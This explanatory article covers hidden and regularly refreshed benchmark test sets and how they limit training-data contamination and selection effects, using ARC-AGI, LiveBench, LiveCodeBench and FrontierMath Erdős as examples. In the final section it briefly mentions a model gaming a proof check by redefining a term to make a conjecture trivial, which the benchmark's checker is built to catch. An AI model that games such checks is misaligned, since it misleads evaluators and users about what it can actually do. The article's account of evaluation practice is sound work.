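# Private and continually refreshed test sets for frontier AI benchmarks

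## What a hidden or refreshed test set is meant to prevent

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, describe it as having three parts: the prompts, the expected outputs, and a function that grades a model's outputs against the expected ones. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software engineering problems. The score is usually the percentage of problems the model gets right.

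A model's score on those 500 problems matters as a sign of how it would do on similar problems, so the questions have to be new to it. Machine learning has an old rule to ensure this. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the rule as a single trick, which is to divide the data in two, let model builders do whatever they like with the training part, and rank their models on the test part. The rule is easy to follow when one person holds all the data and divides it, but nobody does this for language models, which learn from text gathered across the internet.

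### How test questions get into training data

A language model first learns to predict text. At each position in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which falls as the model gives higher probability to the token that actually follows. If the training text includes a test question followed by its answer, the model becomes more likely to give that answer to that question, whether or not it could have worked it out.

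Developers train models on very large amounts of text. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) think it "nearly inevitable" that training data will include benchmark questions, since people copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and other datasets soon after its release. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reports that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on public web text, open and closed datasets, and material generated by other models, among other things. Outsiders can learn little more about what the training data contains. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of Anthropic's public training-data summary for that model, found that the summary describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

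Developers try to remove test questions from training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched the training text for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, and cut the match along with 200 characters on either side, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The cleaning was incomplete, and retraining the model on a corrected dataset would have cost too much, so the paper leaves out several benchmarks that overlapped almost completely with the training text.

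Other steps in preparing the data can work against the cleaning. Developers commonly score web pages for quality with an automatic classifier and keep the best. *Gaperon* (2025) reports how four such classifiers ranked benchmark questions mixed into a large body of web text. One of them, which OLMo 2's developers used on their own data, ranked the questions so high that keeping only the top 5% of documents would leave them in while removing 95% of everything else. A leaked question would then be about 20 times more likely to turn up in training.

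A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model that the company released on September 1, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. A question written in August 2026 should therefore be new to both models.

Developers publish two kinds of cutoff date, and the later one matters for choosing test questions. Anthropic puts the "reliable" cutoff of an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at February 2025, meaning that the model's knowledge is most extensive up to then. But according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data runs to July 2025, so it could include a question from April 2025.

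### Three ways a score can rise without the ability

**Contamination** is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues distinguish exact copies from questions that have been lightly reworded or given an extra opening sentence. They acknowledge a debate over whether the reworded ones should count, since it is hard to tell whether a model is recalling or reasoning. Text-matching filters miss many variants. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, compared the Olmo 3 model's training text with benchmark questions by meaning instead of wording, and found equivalents for 78% of the questions in a set from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

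Contamination can show in a model's answers, as in a case Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report that accompanied the model). Anthropic filtered out documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, and documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with one. Reworded questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, still remained in the training data, along with official solutions. The answer to one AIME question is the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability in lowest terms. The model made a mistake, arrived at 27903/32768, and wrote that 27903 + 32768 = 237. That sum is actually 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the question because the correct probability is 109/128. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation.

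**Selection** can raise a score even if the developer never sees the questions. Every score depends partly on luck, so when a developer submits many versions of a model and reports only the best result, that result is partly due to good luck. This increase is called the selection effect. A related effect occurs when the developer uses each score to adjust the next version. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how, in machine learning competitions, a team's score on the public leaderboard keeps improving while its model's true performance does not.

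**Training on similar material** is the remaining way a score can become misleading. A developer who knows that a test consists of competition mathematics can buy, collect or generate many competition problems and train on them. The model gets better at those problems, and perhaps at little else, but readers take the score as evidence of general mathematical ability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) state explicitly in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this is not malpractice. Definitions of contamination vary, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) also counts exposure to the same kind of material. The narrower definition, which excludes such exposure, is more useful for judging test sets because the two problems have different remedies.

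Hiding the questions prevents contamination for as long as they stay hidden, because nobody can train a model on questions they don't have. Refreshing the test set prevents it by using questions written after a model's training cutoff. These cannot have been in the training data, although very similar older questions may have been.

Hidden and refreshed test sets only partly prevent developers from testing many versions of a model and picking the one that scores best. Unless the owner limits attempts, a developer can submit fifty versions to a hidden test as easily as to a public one. New questions remove any advantage the chosen version had from luck on the old ones, but the developer can then pick again using the new ones.

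Neither hiding nor refreshing a test set prevents developers from training on similar material, because they need only a description of the test to do that. The owner of a hidden test normally has to publish its subject and format so that people can interpret the scores. If a refreshed test keeps the same format between editions, developers can train for that format.

### How much fifteen memorised questions add

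Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions on a 100-question test right by its own ability, but it has memorised the answers to 15 of them, which are no easier or harder than the rest. It gets those 15 right, plus 60% of the other 85, which is 51. Its score is 66%, six points too high.

In general, memorising a share c of the questions raises a model's score from its true accuracy p to p + c(1 − p). The gain is smaller for strong models, which would have answered most of the memorised questions correctly anyway. At a true accuracy of 90%, memorising 15% of the questions adds 1.5 percentage points.

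Whether anyone would notice six points depends on how much the score varies by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its authors might have written. The quantity of interest is the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and the standard error expresses how far a score on one draw typically lands from it. For questions marked right or wrong, the formula is

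SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. With p = 0.6 and n = 100 it comes to 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a model whose true accuracy is 60% will usually score somewhere between about 50% and 70%. A score of 66% would look entirely ordinary.

Suppose a tester suspects contamination and writes 100 new questions of equal difficulty. The expected gap between the old and new scores is six points. The standard error of that gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, or about 6.8 points, so the comparison could not reliably distinguish contamination from noise. A six-point gap would need roughly 500 questions in each set to reach the conventional threshold for significance, and many hidden sets are smaller than that.

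The same formula gives an estimate of how much picking the best of several versions raises a score. If ten versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 60%, and their luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 67.5% on average. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain would be smaller. Still, picking the best of a handful of attempts can raise a score about as much as memorising 15% of the test.

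The simple formula can understate uncertainty. Questions that come in groups carry less information than their number suggests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error three times the one the formula gives. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual method on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to get another 20 right.

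### Kinds of test set

The defences differ in who can read the questions, and when.

| Kind of set | Who can read the questions |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Semi-private | The owner, and any developer whose servers receive the questions when its model takes the test |
| Fully private | The owner alone, who runs the test only on machines under the owner's control |
| Refreshed | Often anyone, after release; the owner regularly adds or swaps in questions written after models' knowledge cutoffs |

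A hidden test set can be semi-private or fully private. The distinction exists because many commercial models run only on their developers' computers, so a tester has to send the questions to the developer over the internet. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that the developer may store these questions and train future models on them. A semi-private set therefore depends on the developer promising, or agreeing by contract, not to do this. A fully private set needs no such promise, but someone has to install the model on the test owner's machines.

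Descriptions of real benchmarks often leave open which kind is meant. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, has a public leaderboard but keeps its test items private and publishes only examples. Items described as "private" could still be sent to developers' servers. The US standards agency NIST has a stricter aim for the evaluation programme it announced in July 2026. The programme's datasets will remain inaccessible to developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

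An old, partial safeguard is to publish the questions but withhold the answers, as the language test GLUE does. This stops a model from memorising the official answers, but a developer can still pay people to answer the published questions.

Researchers call refreshed benchmarks such as LiveBench "dynamic", a broader term that also covers tests made by a program that changes the wording or numbers in old questions. An owner can combine hiding and refreshing by keeping new questions hidden until the next batch is ready.

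Al-Lawati and colleagues note that keeping a test set secret makes it harder for others to verify a result. They also note that constantly replacing its questions takes work and makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, which answered different questions.

### Canary strings

A public benchmark can also carry a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that marks its files as text developers should not train on. Developers who want to exclude the benchmark can search their training text for the string and delete every document that contains it. The practice spread from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, and other benchmarks often reuse the BIG-bench string so that one filter will catch them all.

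*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a second use for the string, which is to let outsiders audit a model. Nobody could guess a long random string, so a model that can complete it must have had it in its training data. Completing the string doesn't prove that the model saw the test questions, because people also paste canary strings into blog posts and discussions about a benchmark.

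Canary strings work only if developers cooperate. As Chen and colleagues note, the strings do nothing to stop a developer who wants to train on the benchmark data. They also fail when someone copies a question to another site without the string, and not all developers acting in good faith use them. The LessWrong post *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the BIG-bench string.

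Google's case has a known explanation. The company searches for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on the canary string. The post's author considers this approach weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger because it catches a question whether or not the string is attached. He added that he would do both if it were up to him. Anthropic, however, lists canary filtering among its methods in the Opus 4.5 system card and names the BIG-bench string in particular. The post's author could not work out from Anthropic's public statements how the string had got through.

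## The case for hidden questions held by an independent body

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, makes the fullest case for hidden test questions. It runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of visual puzzles, and keeps part of each benchmark secret. It does this partly to prevent contamination, but the foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* says that a system's developers must not know the problems either, "or they risk encoding their intelligence into the solution". A developer who has seen a puzzle can work out its rule and write it into a program, which then solves the puzzle without any reasoning ability of its own.

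When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark in the series, in 2026, it released a demonstration program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. The foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it will never report scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, partly because nobody can stop developers from using those games in their work.

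An independent body can give every model the same hidden questions under the same conditions, and it can publish a disappointing result that the developer would have left out. The scores companies report themselves depend on how they prepared the data and worded the prompts. Companies also have an incentive to report high scores. When ARC Prize tightened its rules in November 2025, it noted that companies like to announce ARC scores at product launches and when raising money.

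### What an ARC task looks like

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 contains a few pairs of coloured grids, with each grid at most 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker must infer the rule, apply it to a new input, and get every cell of the output right within two attempts. One task in the technical report *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) requires cropping the grid to a framed area, resizing some coloured shapes, and fitting each into the hole that matches it.

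The tasks require no specialised knowledge. The foundation tested candidate tasks on about 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. Reviewers also looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve and removed the overlap, so that the solution to a public task would not also solve a hidden one.

ARC-AGI-3 instead uses "environments", which are small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level compared with human players, so a model that tries moves at random scores close to zero.

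### The tiers of the dataset

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark's official page, lists four sets of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has three.

| Set | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 tasks | None | Learning the format and training models |
| Public evaluation or demonstration | 120 tasks | 25 games | Developers' own tests in ARC-AGI-2; showing the format in ARC-AGI-3 |
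| Semi-private | 120 tasks | 55 games | Scores for commercial models on the official leaderboard |
| Fully private | 120 tasks | 55 games | Final competition scores |

Developers may use the public tasks however they like. The semi-private tasks reach AI companies' servers during testing, while only a few trusted partners have access to the fully private ones.

Scores on different test sets are comparable only if the sets are equally hard. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation used its human results to sort tasks into the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by only one percentage point between them. A model that does much better on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks than on its hidden ones has therefore probably overfitted, meaning it has learned particulars of the public tasks that don't carry over to new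 ones.

ARC-AGI-3 reverses the balance between public and hidden material because of a weakness in the older design. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours in the prompt. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material, though they could not say whether Google had put it there on purpose or how much it raised the score.

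Such training can help even with tasks the model has never seen. A developer with a thousand public examples can have a model generate and attempt millions of similar tasks, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the successful ones. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, the model will already have practised on similar tasks. The foundation therefore cut the public set to 25 games and gave the hidden games different mechanics.

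The ARC Prize Foundation has been less clear about the difficulty of its hidden games. In April 2026 it wrote that they were significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI. Its *Official Testing Policy* now says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that the foundation expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Until the foundation explains the change, outsiders will find it hard to interpret a gap between public and hidden scores on ARC-AGI-3.

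### How a competition run works

Since 2024 the foundation has held an annual competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Entrants submit a notebook, a file of code that runs from start to finish without help, and any model the code needs. Kaggle runs the notebook on its own machines without internet access.

In 2025 each entry had twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors to attempt 240 tasks, half of them semi-private and half fully private. Entrants never saw the tasks, and their code ran without a network connection, so it could not send the tasks out. After each run the entrant learned only the entry's accuracy on the semi-private half. Kaggle withheld accuracy on the fully private half, which decided the final ranking, until the competition had closed and entrants had published their code.

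Using different tasks for the running score and the final one limits the selection effect. Teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, so some must have scored well on the semi-private tasks by luck. A team that chose its final entry for such a score would not have the same luck on the private tasks. The best private score that year was 24%.

Running everything offline excludes large commercial models that entrants would have to call over the internet, so they have to fit an openly available model onto the hardware provided. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that does this with a version of Alibaba's Qwen that has 176 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The system's developers removed parts of the model, stored most of the remaining parameters at three bits each, and changed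 the surrounding software to save memory. The system scored 87.22% on the running leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, again with four L4 processors and twelve hours.

### Why commercial models get the semi-private set

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their leading models. Anyone who obtained them could run the models without paying, or study them and remove their safeguards. The competition also requires prizewinners to publish their solutions (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*), and these companies would not publish their best models for a prize. To test one of these models, the foundation has to send the questions to the company.

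The foundation's competition excludes commercial models, but people wanted to know how well these models performed. In 2024 the foundation therefore set aside 100 new tasks to check their scores on ARC-AGI-1. These tasks became the first semi-private set. If a company kept them, the competition's fully private set would still be secret.

The foundation requires every company it tests to agree to zero data retention, which means not storing the prompts it receives. It also turns off web search, since a model's search queries could reveal a task. It accepts that tasks may still leak over time, so it plans to replace the benchmark roughly once a year, before there has been much exposure.

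### The ARC Prize Verified rules

Under the ARC Prize Verified programme, which began in November 2025, the foundation recognises only scores it has measured on hidden tasks. It chooses which models to test, and a commercial model qualifies only if its maker is a leading AI company with gross revenue above $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers needs its model to work well on all kinds of tasks, and so has less reason to tune it for one benchmark. The rule excludes honest newcomers as well as small companies that might use a high score to attract investors.

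Companies may not use the tests as a development tool by submitting successive versions and adjusting each based on the last score. The foundation reports a single run instead of an average of several. If a company has a model tested before release, the foundation publishes the result within 30 days of the release, and neither the company nor any other sponsor can delay it further. Anyone who targets the hidden tasks or otherwise manipulates results can lose their place on the leaderboard and be barred from future tests.

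Researchers without a qualifying commercial model can submit an open-source system that performs well on the public tasks. The foundation inspects the code, runs it on the semi-private set, and accepts the new score only if the public and semi-private results agree, which for ARC-AGI-2 means within three percentage points.

That is a strict margin for two sets of 120 tasks. If a system would get half of all such tasks right, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 6.5 points. Chance alone would put such a system outside the margin about two times in three, even if it had not overfit. Matching the sets for difficulty should reduce the variation somewhat, but a failed check is still weak evidence of overfitting.

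The foundation has not kept to all of its limits. It says no run on the semi-private set can cost more than $10,000, yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs that each cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. The higher spending affects fairness, though it did not breach secrecy. A model allowed to spend longer on each game can score higher, and another developer's model might have been held to the cap.

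The foundation's independence also needs some defence, because it takes money from the companies it tests. Five AI developers became sponsors in November 2025, and the foundation also accepts free computing credits. It discloses its donors, denies them access to hidden tasks, and bars board members and staff with a personal interest in a developer from decisions about that developer's results. Three outside academics review the policy, but they do not check each result. Readers therefore have to trust the foundation to follow its rules, although it would have much to lose if someone showed that it had favoured a donor.

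### Other holders

Humanity's Last Exam (2025) uses hidden questions in a smaller role. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, collected very difficult questions from academic experts. They published 2,500 and kept a separate set private. Headline scores come from the public questions, and the two organisations can use the private ones to check whether a model has overfitted to the public set. A developer whose model had overfitted could still announce an inflated public score, and outsiders would learn of the problem only if the two organisations tested the model on the private set and published the result.

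Epoch AI, a research group, holds the FrontierMath set of hard mathematics problems and runs the tests, but OpenAI paid for the problems and has access to most of them. NIST's evaluation programme will keep its datasets from developers. NIST does not depend on donations from AI companies, but it answers to an administration with its own interest in how American models rank.

### OpenAI's o3 in December 2024

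The best-known result on a hidden set came from o3, an OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. The foundation tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1 at two levels of computing effort that OpenAI had specified. It presented the scores at an OpenAI launch event alongside the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. With six samples per task, the model scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks. With 1,024 samples per task, it scored 87.5%, and the foundation later put the cost of that run at $456,000.

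Earlier models had done far worse, with GPT-4o reaching 5% that year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since the foundation publishes those tasks for training. But the foundation had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

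The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored lower. On the same semi-private set, it got 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The foundation marked seven unanswered tasks out of 100 as wrong in the medium run, but correct answers to all seven would have raised the score only to 60%. At the high setting, the model returned only 37 answers, too few for a meaningful score.

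The drop cannot show how much the ARC training contributed to the preview's score, because several other things changed at the same time. OpenAI said the released model had not trained directly on ARC tasks. It was also a different model, had less computing power for each answer, and had been tuned for use as a chat product, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

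The hidden tasks showed that the preview model could solve many puzzles whose answers had never been published. Luck cannot explain the jump from 5% to 75.7%, because the standard error at 75.7% on 100 tasks is only about 4.3 points. The finding depends on OpenAI not having kept the tasks, which the foundation had sent to the company's servers earlier that year to test GPT-4o.

The test could not show whether o3 had become better at reasoning in general or mainly at puzzles in the ARC format. The released o3 scored less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder tasks. The preview's score also gave customers little information about the product they could buy four months later.

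### Where ARC scores stand now

Since then, the leading models have come to score at or near the maximum on all three benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated, meaning the best models score too close together to be ranked by it. Ten entries from three companies have exactly 98.5%.

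Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. The best commercial model scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September.

The most recent scores depend heavily on how the foundation ran the test. In its standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. A second setup uses the developer's own tools for managing long conversations, which also preserve reasoning that the foundation cannot see. On the same hidden games, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the second. The foundation now publishes and labels both kinds of result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100% score for GPT-6.2 came from the second setup.

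Scores on the fully private tasks have risen too. In the 2026 competition, whose results the foundation announced on December 4, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, and the winner reached 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. These systems ran offline, so no AI company received the questions. Their results make it more believable that commercial models could have earned similar scores on the semi-private set without having kept any of its tasks.

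ARC results don't show that systems from either competition entrants or AI companies have become better at reasoning in general. Entrants build their systems specifically for ARC, and AI companies can train their models on games that resemble the public ones in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect a closed model's training data.

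## The case for questions newer than the model

When test questions are secret, readers have to trust whoever holds them. Outsiders can't read the ARC Prize Foundation's hidden tasks, check the official answers, or confirm that a company deleted the tasks it received. Using questions written after a model's training cutoff avoids most of these problems, because those questions were not in its training data, however many websites have copied them since. The test's owner can publish the questions, the answers and each model's responses, so anyone can look for mistakes.

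Readers still have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date. A cautious tester can use the release date instead, because a model cannot have trained on text written after its release.

### LiveBench

LiveBench is a benchmark of about 1,000 questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Many come from recent material, including school mathematics competitions, programming contests, newspaper articles, film synopses and scientific papers. For one task, a program adds common misspellings to the abstract of a new paper, and the model must fix them and change nothing else. The original abstract is the correct answer, so a computer can mark the response. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) uses questions with objectively correct answers partly because AI models acting as judges tend to favour long answers and answers they wrote themselves.

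The plan was to replace a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test would turn over about every six months. Each new batch would stay private for a month before release, and would work like a semi-private set during that time.

LiveBench's updates came less often than planned. The benchmark was online by June 25, 2024, and its paper ranks a version of GPT-4o from November 20 of that year but lists only two completed updates. One added 90 questions, and the other replaced 132, somewhat less than a sixth of the total. White and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates take steady work and computing power, and they limit the leaderboard to 50 models to keep the job manageable.

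LiveBench (2024) makes its questions, code and model answers public, so outsiders can check them for faults. According to its project page, the team removed one reasoning task in June 2024 because ambiguous parsing had produced misleading results.

The same page calls LiveBench "contamination-free". *LiveBench* had changed this to "contamination-limited" by the time it appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The new wording is more accurate. Some of the mathematics questions came from competitions held in 2023 and early 2024, with the prose and the order of the answers altered. A model with a cutoff in mid-2024 could have trained on the originals. For other questions, such as logic puzzles that a program generates, a recent date offers no protection because new puzzles follow an old format.

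### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) attaches a date to every question. It contains 511 problems that appeared on three programming-contest sites (LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces) between May 2023 and May 2024. In the main task, a model writes a program for each problem, and the program has to pass all of that problem's tests, about 17 on average. The dates let testers calculate a model's score for any period. To compare two models fairly, they use only problems that appeared after both models' training cutoffs. Where a developer has not published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date.

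Release dates also let evaluators compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Jain and colleagues report a "stark drop" in three models' scores on newer LeetCode problems. DeepSeek's scores fell on problems released after August 2023, GPT-4o's on those released after October 2023, and Codestral's on those released after January 2024. GPT-4o's drop matches the cutoff that OpenAI had given for it. They conclude that the models had probably trained on the older problems.

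Monthly scores in such a comparison are very noisy. The benchmark had 235 LeetCode problems from 13 months, or about 18 a month. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of a monthly score is about 12 percentage points. A single low score is therefore weak evidence, and the scores have to stay lower to be convincing.

White and colleagues also cite earlier research by Roberts and others, which found that models' performance fell sharply on Codeforces problems published after their training cutoffs. On older problems, performance rose with the number of times a problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Memorisation would produce this pattern, although the link with GitHub could also arise if people post solutions to easy problems more often.

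Other projects use fresh questions in the same way. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. SWE-rebench gives coding agents recent software tasks from GitHub, similar to those in SWE-bench Verified.

### What a drop at the cutoff can show

A model can do worse on newer questions without having memorised the older ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed this with forecasting questions, which ask how likely an event is. They scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions than on the later ones, by enough to fail the usual contamination check.

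This happened because models have more information about the period around their cutoff than about the months that follow. That should matter less for programming contests, since the methods for solving such problems don't go out of date in a few months. But organisers may set harder problems over time, which would create a similar difficulty.

More questions would not solve the problem. Write m for the model's error rate on older questions, m₀ for the error rate it would have had without memorisation, and L for the reduction due to memorisation. Then

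m = m₀ − L

and the tester observes only m. If a model gets 70% of the older questions right, its scores alone are compatible with memorisation having contributed anything from nothing to the full 70 points. The same reasoning applies when scores before and after the cutoff are equal. Memorisation could have raised scores on older questions that happened to be harder.

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to get the missing information. One is to look only at questions close to the cutoff. Difficulty and background knowledge should change gradually over time, while memorisation stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in errors at that date suggests contamination. The jump can understate contamination, however, because websites had little time before the cutoff to copy and discuss the most recent questions.

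The other way is to compare the model with an older one whose training data ended before any of the questions appeared. Suppose the newer model scores 70% on questions from before its cutoff and 55% on later ones, while the older model scores 50% and 42%. The older model can't have memorised either group, so its eight-point fall suggests that the later questions are harder. If the added difficulty affects both models equally, it accounts for eight of the newer model's 15-point fall, leaving seven that memorisation may explain. But an older model too weak to solve many of the easier questions would fall less, making the newer model look more contaminated than it is.

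Zhang and Stadie tested both methods on models to which they had deliberately leaked outcomes, and the methods detected the leaks. Among leading commercial models, they found one case with a clear sign of contamination at the cutoff. Five other models had done better on older questions, but the methods detected no significant contamination at the dates tested.

These results make the drop in scores at a model's training cutoff a less reliable measure of contamination. The case for using new questions is unaffected, because a tester who scores models only on questions from after their cutoffs doesn't need to know how much they memorised from before.

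### New questions that resemble old ones

A question's date shows when someone wrote it, but the idea behind it may be much older. A new contest problem may have an old equivalent in the training text. Spiesberger and colleagues found many such equivalents for Codeforces questions.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on mathematicians' unpublished results, screened candidate problems for its second batch by giving them to several leading models under zero data retention. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that remained.

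One of the ten problems, Problem 2, still resembled published work. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues found in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that three of the four AI systems in the final test solved it, all by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. Several solutions followed his earlier paper almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it.

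Whether the near-duplicate counts against the test depends on what the test is for. Mathematicians also adapt old proofs, and recognising which one to adapt takes some skill. But the solution is not evidence that the systems could invent a new argument. Systems solved three other problems in the same batch with arguments that differed from the human ones, so the near-duplicate does not explain all of their success.

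### Later training and online answers

Developers continue to train a model after pretraining. If this later training uses newer material, the published cutoff may be too early. Zhang and Stadie state that their methods assume a model has not been trained on material from after its cutoff and cannot search for information.

Even a little newer material could matter for forecasting questions, because a news report about the outcome would help a model as much as having seen the question. Zhang and Stadie score forecasts by squared error. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway to the truth, the squared error falls to a quarter of what it was, which is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from having the answer itself.

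A training cutoff offers no protection when a model can search the web during the test. A contest problem from last week is too new to be in the training data, but its solution may already be online. Testers can block or restrict web access. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test, based on First Proof's referee reports, in which AI systems may search the web but not GitHub or the First Proof site, and the researchers check which websites the systems visit. Blocking known sites is less secure than blocking the whole web, since someone may have copied the answer elsewhere.

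### Scores from different months

When a benchmark changes its questions, a model's score can change even though the model has not. LiveBench's update policy makes this likely because White and colleagues prioritize replacing the oldest and the easiest tasks. If a model scores 80% on the sixth of the test they remove and 50% on its replacement, its overall score falls by five points.

A 65% score from June is therefore not comparable with a 65% score from December. Comparing them fairly requires rerunning the older models on the new questions, which costs money each time. LiveCodeBench avoids part of this cost by keeping old problems and letting readers choose which period's problems to compare models on, though as training cutoffs get later, fewer problems are new to every model.

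### Problems that nobody has solved

The strictest version of this approach uses problems with no known solution, so a model can't have memorised one. In August 2026 Epoch AI, which holds the main FrontierMath set, created a separate benchmark of such problems with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website cataloguing the questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. The benchmark's 68 conjectures are the unsolved problems he thought most significant and difficult.

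One Erdős problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. If a set of n members starts at 1 and doubles each time, its largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that other sets of n members could make the largest smaller only by a constant factor, however large n became. The question dates from 1931.

Marking an unsolved problem is difficult because there is no answer to compare with. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore requires the model to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A separate program then confirms that the proof addresses the exact statement in the benchmark and makes no unauthorised assumptions. This catches, for example, a model that redefines a term to make the problem trivial.

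Each model gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet connection, but it can use an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

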